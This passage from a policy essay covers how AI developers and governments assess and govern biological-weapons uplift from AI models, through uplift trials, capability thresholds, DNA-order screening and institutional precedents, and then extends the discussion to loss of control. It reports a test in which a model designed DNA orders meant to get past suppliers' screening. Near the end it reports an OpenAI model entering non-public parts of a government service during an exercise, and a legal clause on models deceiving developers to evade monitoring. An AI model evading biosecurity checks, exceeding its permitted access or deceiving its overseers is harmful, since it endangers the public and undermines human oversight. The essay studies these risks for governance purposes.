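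Knowledge tests are the cheapest way to gather evidence. On a virology exam that includes images, Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, while human experts averaged 22%. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer planning tasks, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. In another test, the model had to design DNA orders that would get past suppliers' checks, and it met all the criteria for one target out of ten. Anthropic plans to drop that test because the automatic grading can pass designs that would not work and fail some that might. High scores on these tests are a reason to investigate further, but they cannot show whether a person could carry out the work.

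Experts then try to misuse the model. For Mythos 5.1, they mostly used a version without safety training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and 4 means rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemists, two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4, but with so few experts, one person's rating can change the results a lot.

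Anthropic also uses defensive problems as a stand-in for offensive ones. In one exercise, biologists paired with specialists in using AI had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The teams with plant disease specialists scored only slightly higher than those with general microbiologists, and the graders could not reliably tell their plans apart. A model that helps a generalist catch up with a specialist on defence benefits farmers, but it may help an attacker in the same way.

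### Measuring uplift

None of these tests measures uplift directly. That takes a controlled trial of people with and without the model, and its result is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Suppose researchers give 200 novices a laboratory task and let half of them use a chatbot. If 12 of the 100 with the chatbot succeed and 5 of the 100 without it do, the uplift, or difference between the success rates, is 7 percentage points. The success rate is also 2.4 times as high with the chatbot. On an easier task where success rose from 60% to 67%, uplift would again be 7 points, but the rate would be only about 1.1 times as high. The difference in points is more useful for estimating harm. If 20 people of similar skill attempted the task in earnest, 7 points of uplift would mean 1.4 more successes on average, though a laboratory trial cannot measure how many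 people will try.

Such trials are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) looked at seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported one. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups could use a version of Claude without safeguards and others could not, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The trial measured only planning, and someone who can write a good plan may still lack the laboratory skills to carry it out, such as keeping cells alive.

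### The trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone and without instruction on tasks that together resemble making a virus, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

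Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The measured uplift was about −1.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

With only nine successes in all, the trial's margin of error is as important as its main result. Hong and colleagues divided the success rate with AI by the rate without it and got 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Applying those ratios to the internet group's 6.6% gives a rough idea of the effects that would fit the data:

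| | Ratio | Success rate with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 0.24 | 1.6% | −5.0 points |
| Observed | 0.79 | 5.2% | −1.4 points |
| High end of the interval | 2.62 | 17.2% | +10.7 points |

The conversion is approximate because the 6.6% comes from only five people and is itself uncertain. Still, the trial could have missed an effect larger than the one in the invented example above. The researchers calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

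The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the study on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. In both forecasts, AI slightly more than doubled the success rate, and the interval does not exclude an effect that large. But the results are strong evidence against a gain of 20 percentage points, because almost everyone failed.

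Other results suggest a smaller benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

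### What developers have decided

In May 2025, before the trial started, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous uplift, according to the model's *System card* (2025). In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced a similar precaution, treating the product as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry.

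By 2026 Anthropic routinely treated its strongest models as having reached CB-1, and the harder decisions were about whether they had reached CB-2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, put both models below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also treated that model as CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic gave the same reason as for Mythos 5.1, which had produced few new ideas, misjudged practical constraints and presented over-optimistic plans until someone challenged it. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of these weaknesses.

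In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who regularly reviews these documents, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed its mind. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 seven weeks earlier, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz expects that some model will eventually make a sudden jump and doubts that this method will detect it in advance.

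*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reaches a similar verdict on the earlier model, accepting that it was probably below CB-2 but objecting that the decision relied on the subjective opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. It also estimates that people doing one of the comparison tasks had two to ten times the model's resources, which could make the model look weaker than it is.

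Anthropic has also changed the threshold itself. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to cover models that assisted "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", before Anthropic narrowed it to models that could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the June card also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which arguably meets the old description. The change had less practical effect than it might have, because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and later models tighter biological safeguards than CB-1 required. Still, a company can change its own threshold just before a model reaches it, whereas a legislature would have had to vote on the change if it had written the original wording into law.

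### The sceptics' case and the reply

Hong and colleagues' results support the view that the danger is exaggerated. Models that beat experts on exams did not measurably change how many novices finished the work. The trial also gave participants a stocked laboratory, so they avoided some of the problems a criminal would face, such as buying materials without attracting attention. Chin, writing in September 2025, knew of no credible claim that a model had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon. People who think the danger is exaggerated believe developers are restricting useful science because of test scores.

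Those who favour safeguards reply that the trial tested models from mid-2025, and that developers have released several stronger generations since. Many participants also used the models poorly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Poor use is only a partial explanation, though, because heavier users did no better at growing cells. More importantly, the trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, the people CB-2 is about.

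Both sides can accept the result and still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would help a novice build a weapon, and Hong and colleagues' interval does not rule it out either. A policy of adding safeguards until someone disproves the danger is reasonable when the worst outcome is a pandemic, but it may never end. Researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as in this trial, to reliably detect a doubling from 6.6%. Developers would have replaced the models by the time the researchers finished.

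### Safeguards and who pays for them

Once Anthropic treats a model as CB-1, it runs classifiers on conversations in real time, vets people who want exemptions, pays outsiders to find weaknesses and guards the model against theft. It also sells its strongest model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The system against CSAM offers customers no comparable vetted access.

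Attackers are rare, so most requests a biology classifier blocks will be innocent, as with CSAM classifiers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Blocks have also served their intended purpose. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had cut off scientists whose use of Claude "could support" weapons development, a weaker claim than saying they were developing weapons.

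Because developers adjust safeguards after release, a test at launch soon goes out of date. The nonprofit SecureBio regularly puts 542 biology questions to models from ten developers to check whether the models refuse the dangerous ones and answer the harmless ones. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to 57% in early November.

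None of this binds a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company may publish what another considers too dangerous to release, and that users can then remove the safeguards, much as offenders retrain image generators.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

A would-be attacker who got good advice from a model would still need materials, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply them. This gives governments a second place to intervene that does not depend on measuring uplift at all. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* explains that suppliers check both the order and the buyer. In outline, the process has four steps:

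1. The supplier compares the order with a list of *sequences of concern*, stretches of genetic code associated with dangerous organisms or toxins.
2. If the order closely matches something on the list, the supplier holds it for review.
3. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material.
4. If doubts remain, the supplier can refuse the order and report it. The 2024 US rules told suppliers to report suspicious orders to the FBI and keep records, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*.

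This closely resembles hash matching, but a match means something different:

| | Hash matching for CSAM | DNA order screening |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | An upload with fingerprints of known images | An order with known dangerous sequences |
| A match usually means | The file is illegal | The customer needs checking |
| Legitimate customers | Almost none | Many, including vaccine researchers |
| Main blind spot | New images | New sequences unlike any on the list |

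The blind spot is more worrying in biology because an expert may not be able to tell what an unfamiliar sequence does, whereas an analyst can usually recognise a new abuse image. AI that designs new sequences could therefore weaken the screening of DNA orders, which is meant to back up the safeguards on AI. Anthropic's test of this screening suggests that its models can already get past some checks, but can't reliably do so with a design that would work.

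A buyer refused by one supplier can also try another, much as terrorist recruiters moved between social networks. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want enough secrecy that an attacker cannot work out which suppliers are lax. As with hash lists, this secrecy makes the system harder for outsiders to check.

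### Screening rules in late 2026

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the US government first issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. In May 2025 a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers then spent about 18 months not knowing what would follow.

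The replacement rules came on 5 November 2026. They require researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in the journal *Science*. The government will phase the rules in over 340 days, ending in October 2027. The 2024 version let suppliers attest to their own compliance, and Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verification real progress.

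The policy has large gaps. It does not cover researchers without federal funding or the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who supports the policy, warned that someone could split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that there are other ways to alter DNA. She would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparation, which also help against natural outbreaks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to do much of the work, and Endy was unsure it would get the money.

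NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that only Congress can extend the duty to screen to those without federal grants. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in January would require all gene synthesis companies to screen (Machine Herald, 2026). The industry supports binding rules, as Hopkins (2026) notes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Technology companies, by Farid's account, stalled for five years over CSAM. A likely reason for the difference is that DNA suppliers that screen have to compete with suppliers that save money by not screening.

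European rules are less settled. The British government published screening guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a draft Biotech Act, which needed approval from the European Parliament and member states. Hopkins expects American rules to influence foreign suppliers anyway, because they will have to meet those rules to sell to American laboratories. The EU has gone further with AI developers. Its code of practice for general-purpose models lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

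### Institutes, an industry forum and access

Governments have set up their own testing bodies. Britain created its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) after hosting the first international AI summit in November 2023, building on a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. Its American counterpart, inside NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major models before release. That autumn, the two institutes jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, among other subjects. Unlike most companies, governments can employ testers with security clearances to judge whether an answer comes close to classified knowledge about weapons. But the agreements were voluntary, so the institutes depended on developers to cooperate.

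The developers share work through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum and Sentinel Bio both helped pay for Hong and colleagues' trial and had representatives on its advisory board. The board authorised publication, and the funders gave input on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The Forum has an obvious conflict of interest in paying for research on its own members' products, but advance registration, blind assessment and an independent statistician protected the trial well against it. According to Chin, the Forum's members also agree that they should assess threats from CBRN, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, so the same safety frameworks already extend to loss of control.

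Other outsiders have uneven access. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, had 10 business days to test Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Its work was about whether AI is speeding up AI research. Frontier Design, which ran the crop disease exercise for Mythos 5.1, also tested Opus 5.5 before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). SecureBio has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and had access to unpublished evidence for that review.

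For Mythos 5.1, though, Anthropic gave outside evaluators a near-final model to assess for risks such as autonomy but disclosed no independent assessment of its biological abilities, an omission that the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes. Biological weapons, the more widely condemned danger, therefore received less outside scrutiny than autonomy, which is more disputed. Secrecy may be part of the reason, since showing an evaluator how a model writes software worries a developer much less than showing how it answers questions about weapons.

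## How institutions outside AI grew beyond their first task

The bodies that test AI models are only a few years old, so most of the evidence on whether an institution can grow beyond its first task comes from other fields. The political scientist Ernst Haas argued in the 1950s that cooperation on one subject should create pressure to cooperate on others. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that early success may only mean that governments started with something easy.

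### Haas and spillover

Haas studied the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded by treaty in 1951. Jean Monnet, the French planner behind it, wanted to remove the risk of another war between France and Germany. According to *Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005), he settled for coal and steel after his attempts at federalism and a joint army failed. Most supporters expected the scheme to spread to other industries, which makes it a pilot case.

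Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, describe how Haas and his followers thought the spread would happen. In outline:

1. Governments put one sector under a common body.
2. That sector turns out to depend on others. A common steel market works badly if railways charge more to carry foreign steel, so anyone who wants the market to work has a reason to add transport.
3. Companies, unions and political parties that benefit take some of their lobbying to the new body and ask for more.
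4. The body's staff, who would like a larger role, help governments put together deals in which each concedes something and gains something else.
5. The extension exposes further gaps, and the process starts again.

Haas called this *spillover*. The second step, *functional spillover*, differs from ordinary bureaucratic growth because it applies only when the first task can't be done properly without the second. Niemann and Schmitter add that politicians must find the connection compelling. In their example, European countries that wanted to abolish passport checks at their shared borders needed common rules on visas and asylum, since a person admitted by one country could then travel to the rest.

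Many AI pilot cases lack such a connection. A hash list of abuse images works just as well whether or not anyone regulates the risk of losing control of AI. DNA screening is a better candidate because it is weak at detecting AI-designed sequences, which gives the people who run it their own reason to want limits on AI that can design them.

### Haas's doubts

Niemann and Schmitter write that Haas at first thought spillover was more or less automatic and expected a European political community within about 12 years. Ruggie and colleagues write that he set no timetable and that careless readers added the idea that spillover was automatic. Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, co-wrote both accounts. The process stalled in 1965, when President Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from the Community's meetings for months.

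By the 1970s Haas had given up on his theory. In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration* (1976), he argued that governments no longer behaved as the theory assumed. They did not reliably favour regional partners over outsiders or work towards a definite set of final institutions. They had also stopped making small, separate decisions, because they saw how issues were connected and wanted to avoid piecemeal solutions. That last change matters for anyone who announces a pilot case as a first step. Spillover works partly because governments do not look far ahead, and a government that can see where the steps lead may start arguing about the final outcome at the first one.

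European integration revived in the 1980s and eventually produced a common currency. In an introduction he finished weeks before he died, Haas concluded that his approach was "no longer obsolescent". But he had always doubted that it would work the same way outside Europe. When he examined more than 40 years of international labour conventions, he found few of the effects he had predicted. Ruggie and colleagues see public attention as another obstacle. Officials and lobbyists can quietly extend a scheme while voters ignore it, but this becomes much harder once voters notice that some people lose from it.

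The coal and steel body's history fits the theory poorly. Alter and Steinberg found in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (2007) that governments and companies regularly ignored the body's rules. In 1954 its executive admitted that breaking the pricing rules was more the norm than the exception. Governments rejected a proposed transport community, although transport was the sector Haas's reasoning pointed to. When a glut of coal caused a crisis in 1959, France, Germany and Italy refused to give the executive emergency powers. Governments did agree to such powers for steel in 1981, partly because the powers would expire with the treaty in 2002.

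Yet parts of the design lasted. Negotiators used the coal and steel treaty as a template for the common market, and they copied its procedure for referring legal questions to the European Court, a procedure that later became very important. People can evidently reuse parts of a pilot case that did its own job badly. Alter and Steinberg suggest that even the executive's weakness may have helped, by reassuring governments that they would stay in control. That reassurance had a drawback, because the common market's founders also gave their new institutions weaker enforcement powers than the old ones had on paper.

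### Why a good record may say little

Downs and colleagues were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties, even though violations are rarely punished. These scholars blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or economic upheaval, and recommended help and discussion over sanctions. Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but disagreed that this supported the recommendation. They gave the analogy of a school board that cuts its orchestra's rehearsals and counts no more wrong notes at concerts than before. The orchestra may simply have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom sign ones they expect to break.

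The missing measure is *depth of cooperation*, or how far states depart from what they would have done without the treaty. States can comply perfectly with a shallow treaty while changing almost nothing about their behavior.

A standard game shows why depth matters. Two governments repeatedly choose whether to keep an agreement or cheat. Each gets R per round if both keep it and P if both cheat. A government that cheats while the other complies gets T, the temptation payoff, for that round. Suppose each government cheats forever once the other has cheated. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a point in the next round is worth now.

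Keeping the agreement forever is worth R/(1−δ). Cheating now is worth T + δP/(1−δ), since the cheat collects T once and P ever after. Keeping it is at least as good when:

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

Let R be 3 and P be 1. The table compares an easy agreement, which offers little reward for cheating, with a hard one.

| | Easy agreement | Hard agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation, T | 3.5 | 6 |
| Lowest δ at which cooperation holds | 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
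| Value of complying if δ is 0.4 | 5 | 5 |
| Value of cheating if δ is 0.4 | 4.2 | 6.7 |

Governments with a discount factor (δ) of 0.4 would always keep the easy agreement but break the hard one immediately. An observer who saw them keep only the easy agreement would learn that δ is at least 0.2. If the observer had initially considered every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, their estimate of the chance that these governments could sustain the hard agreement would rise from 40% to 50%, which is some evidence but a weak basis for a strategy.

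More patient governments still need stronger enforcement for the hard agreement. If the discount factor δ is 0.95 and punishment is temporary, one round of punishment deters cheating on the easy agreement, while the hard one takes two. Downs and colleagues got a similar result from a tariff model with the same discount factor. A 5% tariff cut needed only two rounds of punishment, but even permanent punishment could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

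Their best historical evidence comes from trade. Under the old world trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members approved retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made rulings and retaliation close to automatic. (That enforcement has since weakened. The appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments.)

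Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. In the game, these changes lower T. This allows a more hopeful view of pilot cases, because a first agreement might lead companies to find cheap ways to comply, which would make the second agreement easier than it looked.

### The ozone treaties

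Something similar happened with the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Downs and colleagues considered the agreement shallow, since most of the cuts in emissions came before countries had ratified it. They cited economists who thought the polluters had been willing to make those cuts anyway.

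That was a fair description of the early years, but the agreement soon required more of its members. In 1990 the parties decided to phase out CFCs entirely by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Chemical companies had developed substitutes by then, which reduced the temptation to cheat. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

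Parties to the Montreal Protocol can speed up cuts in chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, and the decision binds all parties without another round of ratification. Adding a new family of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

In Kigali in 2016, the parties amended the Montreal Protocol to cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These gases do almost no harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and industry had adopted them largely to replace the chemicals that the protocol was phasing out. Solving the first problem had made a second one worse, and many of the same companies, officials and funding arrangements could deal with both. This is about as close to functional spillover as real cases come. The amendment came 29 years after the protocol, and its targets were still gases that people could measure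 by the tonne.

### From drug money to weapons programmes

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, moved much further from its first task. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the precedents for a body that would set global AI safety standards.

Leaders of the G7 countries created the task force in July 1989, when the drug trade was earning an estimated $300 billion a year and could move its profits through ordinary banks. According to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), its 16 founding members agreed on 40 Recommendations within a year, and in 1991 they began checking whether members followed them. It then expanded in stages:

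| Year | What changed | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Proceeds of all serious crimes, beyond drugs | Members widened its scope |
| 2001 | Terrorist finance | Members adopted special recommendations after the attacks of 11 September |
| 2012 | Finance for the spread of weapons of mass destruction | Members widened its mandate again |
| 2019 | Permanent status | Ministers replaced its fixed-term mandate with an open-ended one |

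The source for the 1996 step is *FATF*, a page by Belgium's financial intelligence unit, CTIF-CFI. The special recommendations on terrorist finance numbered eight at first and later nine, according to *20 years*, an earlier history of the FATF.

Expansion was easy because the recommendations are not legally binding, as the commentary *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012–2020* points out. Members could agree on a new standard without amending a treaty or waiting for dozens of parliaments to ratify one. They could assess one another against it and name the countries that fell short. National legislatures afterwards came under pressure to pass laws that matched a standard they had not voted on.

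Much of the technique for tracing drug money carried over to terrorist financing. Banks identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments, and investigators can use those records whatever crime they suspect. But drug traffickers have large amounts of dirty money to hide, while terrorists may need only a small amount of clean money. FATF estimates that the 11 September attackers spent $500,000 on planning. A bank that looks for large unexplained deposits could easily miss payments on that scale.

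FATF's own anniversary history calls its first 30 years a success, but FATF's 2022 review was more mixed. JD Supra reported that 76% of countries had by then satisfactorily implemented the recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. One of the central problems is finding out who really owns a company. Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* reports the review's finding that 52% of countries had the necessary laws for this, but only 9% were getting the required results. The 9% is a better guide than the 52% to how much has changed for someone hiding money behind a shell company.

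### The ban on biological weapons

Governments condemned biological weapons more widely than money laundering or ozone-depleting refrigerants, but did far less to build institutions to control them. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, has no inspectors and no body that verifies compliance.

The Biological Weapons Convention was a kind of pilot case. Negotiators had been discussing biological and chemical weapons together until Britain proposed in 1968 that they deal with biological weapons first, because agreement looked easier there. The final text commits its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and in 1993 governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which set up an international inspectorate. The first ban did lead to a second, but governments never extended the inspectorate to cover biological weapons.

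The biological weapons ban was easy to agree on partly because it seemed to require little sacrifice. Many military planners thought germs too slow and unpredictable to be useful, and the United States had renounced its own programme in 1969. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the ban was therefore a shallow commitment for several signatories. It would have been a deep one for the Soviet Union, whose scientists went on to build a vast secret weapons programme that President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

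From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and company secrets. In 2006 the convention's members approved a support unit with three staff. In 2022 they set up another working group to consider verification and other issues.

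Inspection is difficult because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and an attacker needs much less material than with chemicals. Biological uplift scored badly on several tests of an unambiguous harm for the same reason. People can agree that something is evil without knowing what an inspector should look for. There was also little functional pressure to add inspections, because a ban can appear to work for decades when nobody checks compliance.

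### Did aviation, nuclear safety and disease control start small?

Of the three precedents for starting small in the essay that GCSP republished, only one fits well.

Aviation mostly contradicts the claim. Delegates at a 1910 conference tried to write general rules for flying and failed. The next attempt, the Paris Convention of 1919, was also broad. It covered control of airspace, aircraft registration, certificates of airworthiness and pilots' licences, and it set up a permanent commission. In 1944, delegates from 52 states met in Chicago and took about five weeks to write the broad convention that still governs civil flying and created the International Civil Aviation Organization. They could not agree on who could fly which commercial routes, and left most of that to agreements between pairs of countries. The organisation later took on new subjects, such as aircraft noise in 1971 and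 security against hijackers in 1974, but it grew from a treaty that was already comprehensive.

The evidence from nuclear safety is mixed. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 with a wide remit that included promoting nuclear power, checking that countries did not divert material to weapons, and writing safety standards, which were mostly advisory. Binding international law on reactor safety began more narrowly. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted conventions on notifying other countries of accidents and on emergency help. A convention on the safety of nuclear power plants followed in 1994. This looks like the path the essay describes, except that a broad agency had already existed for almost 30 years and had the staff to prepare the texts.

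Disease control is the best example, but it expanded slowly. Twelve states held the first international conference on quarantine in 1851. The first treaty to take effect, in 1892, covered cholera on ships using the Suez Canal. Governments later added plague and yellow fever, and in 1951 the World Health Organization adopted regulations for six diseases. The list shrank to three by 1981, partly because vaccination had wiped out smallpox. Governments did not replace the list until after the SARS outbreak of 2003. In 2005, 113 years after the cholera treaty, they agreed to report any event that might become an international emergency. Advocates of pilot cases who expect AI to change the world within a decade or two would need AI institutions to expand much faster.

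### What the growing institutions had in common

Institutions that grew usually had something their members could count or check. Ozone negotiators gave each chemical a number for how much it damages the ozone layer, so they could add up a country's total. FATF's assessors rate each country on each recommendation. Rules on oil pollution at sea worked much better once compliance was easy to check. From 1954 governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge, but discharges were hard to observe and captains widely ignored the limits. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see in port. Downs and colleagues report that compliance became almost perfect, partly because ships could be detained, at a cost to the operator of about $20,000 a day.

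A permanent staff and a legal way to add targets also helped institutions expand, particularly after a disaster. Hijackings, Chernobyl, the 11 September attacks and SARS each created a sudden demand for rules, and officials who already knew the subject could draft those rules within months or a few years. The Biological Weapons Convention also has an amendment procedure and regular review conferences, but these have not been enough because it has so few staff and no agreed way to measure compliance.

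All of this comes from a biased sample, because people write histories of the institutions that survived. Without counting the failures, nobody can tell whether starting with a narrow task works better than starting with a broad one. Suppose governments founded 40 institutions with a narrow task and 10 with a broad one, and 6 of the narrow ones and 3 of the broad ones grew into important institutions. Two-thirds of the successes would have started with a narrow task, but the narrow institutions would have succeeded only 15% of the time, compared with 30% for the broad ones.

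Some of the failures also looked promising for a while. In 1922 the main naval powers limited their battleships and aircraft carriers, which were few, expensive and easy to count. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which is the kind of growth that supporters of pilot cases hope for. But compliance was already poor. Downs and colleagues note that two American carriers were almost 3,000 tons over the limit, and that one Japanese and one Italian cruiser were each 20% larger than announced. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

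## Extending the machinery to loss of control and other disputed risks

Loss of control gives regulators much less to measure or inspect than ozone-depleting gases or ships' ballast tanks do. Developers and legislators already govern this risk anyway, mostly with tools they also use for biological weapons. The table assesses each of the five parts of governance capacity for loss of control and for a second disputed risk, large-scale persuasion by AI.

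| Part | Loss of control | Large-scale persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Partly carries over | Hardly carries over |
| Testing | Carries over for abilities, badly for conduct | Carries over for measuring effects |
| Expert body | Mostly carries over | Hardly carries over |
| Legal power | Partly, mainly as duties to disclose | Partly in the EU, hardly in the United States |
| Sharing and oversight | Reporting forms carry over, triggers do not | Partly carries over |

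### Thresholds and definitions

Developers set capability thresholds for biology and also for risks closer to loss of control. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, assesses biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research) within one framework. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), Astra reached "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for both biology and self-improvement, while Sol stayed below High on self-improvement.

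A threshold for AI self-improvement is only a proxy for loss-of-control risk. A model that is good at AI research could help produce systems that nobody can oversee, but it might also do exactly what its operators ask. A developer can use the threshold to judge when disobedience would be more dangerous, but not whether to expect it.

The disputed categories have also been less stable. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion and model autonomy alongside cybersecurity and weapons. Its April 2025 revision kept biology and cybersecurity but dropped persuasion from the tracked list and replaced autonomy with self-improvement.

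Legislators and regulators have defined loss of control more directly, but their definitions differ. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For incident reports, California's SB 53 counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

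A recent case shows how an incident can fall between these definitions. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Most people would want a regulator to hear about this. But nobody was hurt, so it probably would not count as loss of control under the California definition, and the deception clause would apply only if the model had also misled OpenAI. Under the EU's description, it depends on whether OpenAI could still direct the model at the time and simply had not noticed what it was doing.

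So thresholds can be used here too, but they measure something related to the risk rather than the risk itself. The definitions of the risk are usable in law but are not yet consistent with each other.

### Tests that a model may recognise

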